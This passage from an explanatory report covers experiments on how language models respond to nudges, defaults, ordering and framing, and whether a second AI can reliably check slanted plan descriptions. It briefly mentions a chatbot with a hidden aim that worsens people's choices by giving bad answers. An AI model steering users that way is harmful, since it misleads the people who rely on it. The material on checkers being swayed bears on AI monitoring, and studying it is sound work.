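People also didn't seem to learn anything lasting. When they faced new scenarios about a gym membership and a cinema ticket without AI, the sunk cost and decoy effects were about the same in all four groups. The default version had improved choices by giving people answers, and a chatbot with a hidden aim worsens choices in much the same way, by giving bad answers.

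Participants took a median of 6 minutes without AI and nearly 10 with the default or reflective version. The share of attentive participants who finished fell from 94% without AI to 70% with the default version and 65% with the reflective one. People who left differed from those who stayed, so the groups were no longer fully comparable. BIT calculated that, under the worst assumptions about who left, several of the effects could shrink considerably or reverse.

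Two other, simpler changes are leaving out the recommendation and placing the source material before the summary. The benefit of leaving out the recommendation was uncertain in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. Placing the source material first reduced the summary's immediate influence in the Amazon experiment.

### Using a second AI as a checker

The council could have a second AI read the engineers' whole file in minutes and check whether the text on plan A is fair. But experiments where language models make choices suggest that slanted presentation influences many of them more than it does people.

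Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to look at some of the contents first. When one basket was the default, people ended up with it 88% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%.

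Those models are now old. The published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that newer models trained to reason at length sometimes respond to nudges about as much as people do, but they do so inconsistently and use a lot of computing power.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested 17 models as shoppers in more than 80,000 trials. Each model opened two similar products in a simulated online shop and put one in the basket. In some trials, one product had an extra line, such as a claim that it was a best seller or an expert's top pick. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of being chosen.

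| Shopper | Viewed first | Extra line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | 0 (not significant) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | +1 (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 (not significant) | +37 |
| GPT-4o | −10 (not significant) | +31 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | +13 |
| People | +4 (not significant) | +10 |

The models differ from one another as strikingly as they differ from people. One model nearly always chose the first product, and another tended to avoid it. The extra line had an even larger effect when the two products had the same price and rating, adding 62 points for GPT-4o and 53 for GPT-5. The human figures come from only 30 people and don't cover that condition.

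Responding to an extra line such as an expert's recommendation isn't always a mistake, because the recommendation is some evidence of quality, but responding to a change of wording is harder to defend. *A Cue's Hidden Price* compared two otherwise matched products, one with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The researchers raised the price of the first product until a model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o reached that point when the first product cost 22% more than the second, and Claude Sonnet when it cost about 8% more. The wording had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o might therefore be poor at checking whether "90% chance of holding" makes plan A look too good.

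A model that checks a plan may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote it, because language models learn from much the same human text. If one model does both, the phrases it tends to write may also be the ones that influence it most. The checking model also reads the slanted text itself, including its emphasis.

Instructions can help. In the shopping experiment, telling a model that its user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the extra line, but telling it that the user valued them highly made it choose the recommended product nearly every time. The instructions changed how much the model followed recommendations more than they made it judge carefully, so the council would have to know in advance which kind of slant to instruct it against.

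Shuffling the order is a more dependable remedy for order effects. Suppose a checker recommends plan A in 70% of runs when A is listed first and in 40% when it is listed second. A council that always lists A first would see strong support for it. If the council runs both orders equally often, it gets an average of 55% and can see the 30-point order effect. Five plans can be listed in 120 different orders, but five runs are enough to put each plan first once.

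Averaging the verdicts over balanced orders can still mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model in the price experiment, chose the first option about 97% of the time. Over balanced orders, such a model gives each plan about half of its votes, so the result looks like a near tie even though the model has barely compared the plans. The council should therefore check whether the verdict changes with the order and, if it does, count it as no verdict. The same test works for framing if the checker is given one version that states the chance of holding and another that states the chance of failure.

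Comparing several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misjudges 20% of plans and the council follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. This rises to about 13% if half of each model's mistakes come from texts that mislead all three, and to 20% if all their mistakes are shared. The large differences between models in the shopping and pricing experiments suggest that many of their weaknesses are not shared. The doctors' traffic light used the same idea, averaging three models from different families.

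A missing fact is the hardest case, because a checker that reads only the plan doesn't have that fact either. Three models could agree that the text on plan A is accurate even though it omits the bridge closure. They would also need the engineers' file, and even with it they might miss the closure, since the AI judge of clinical notes was poor at spotting omissions.
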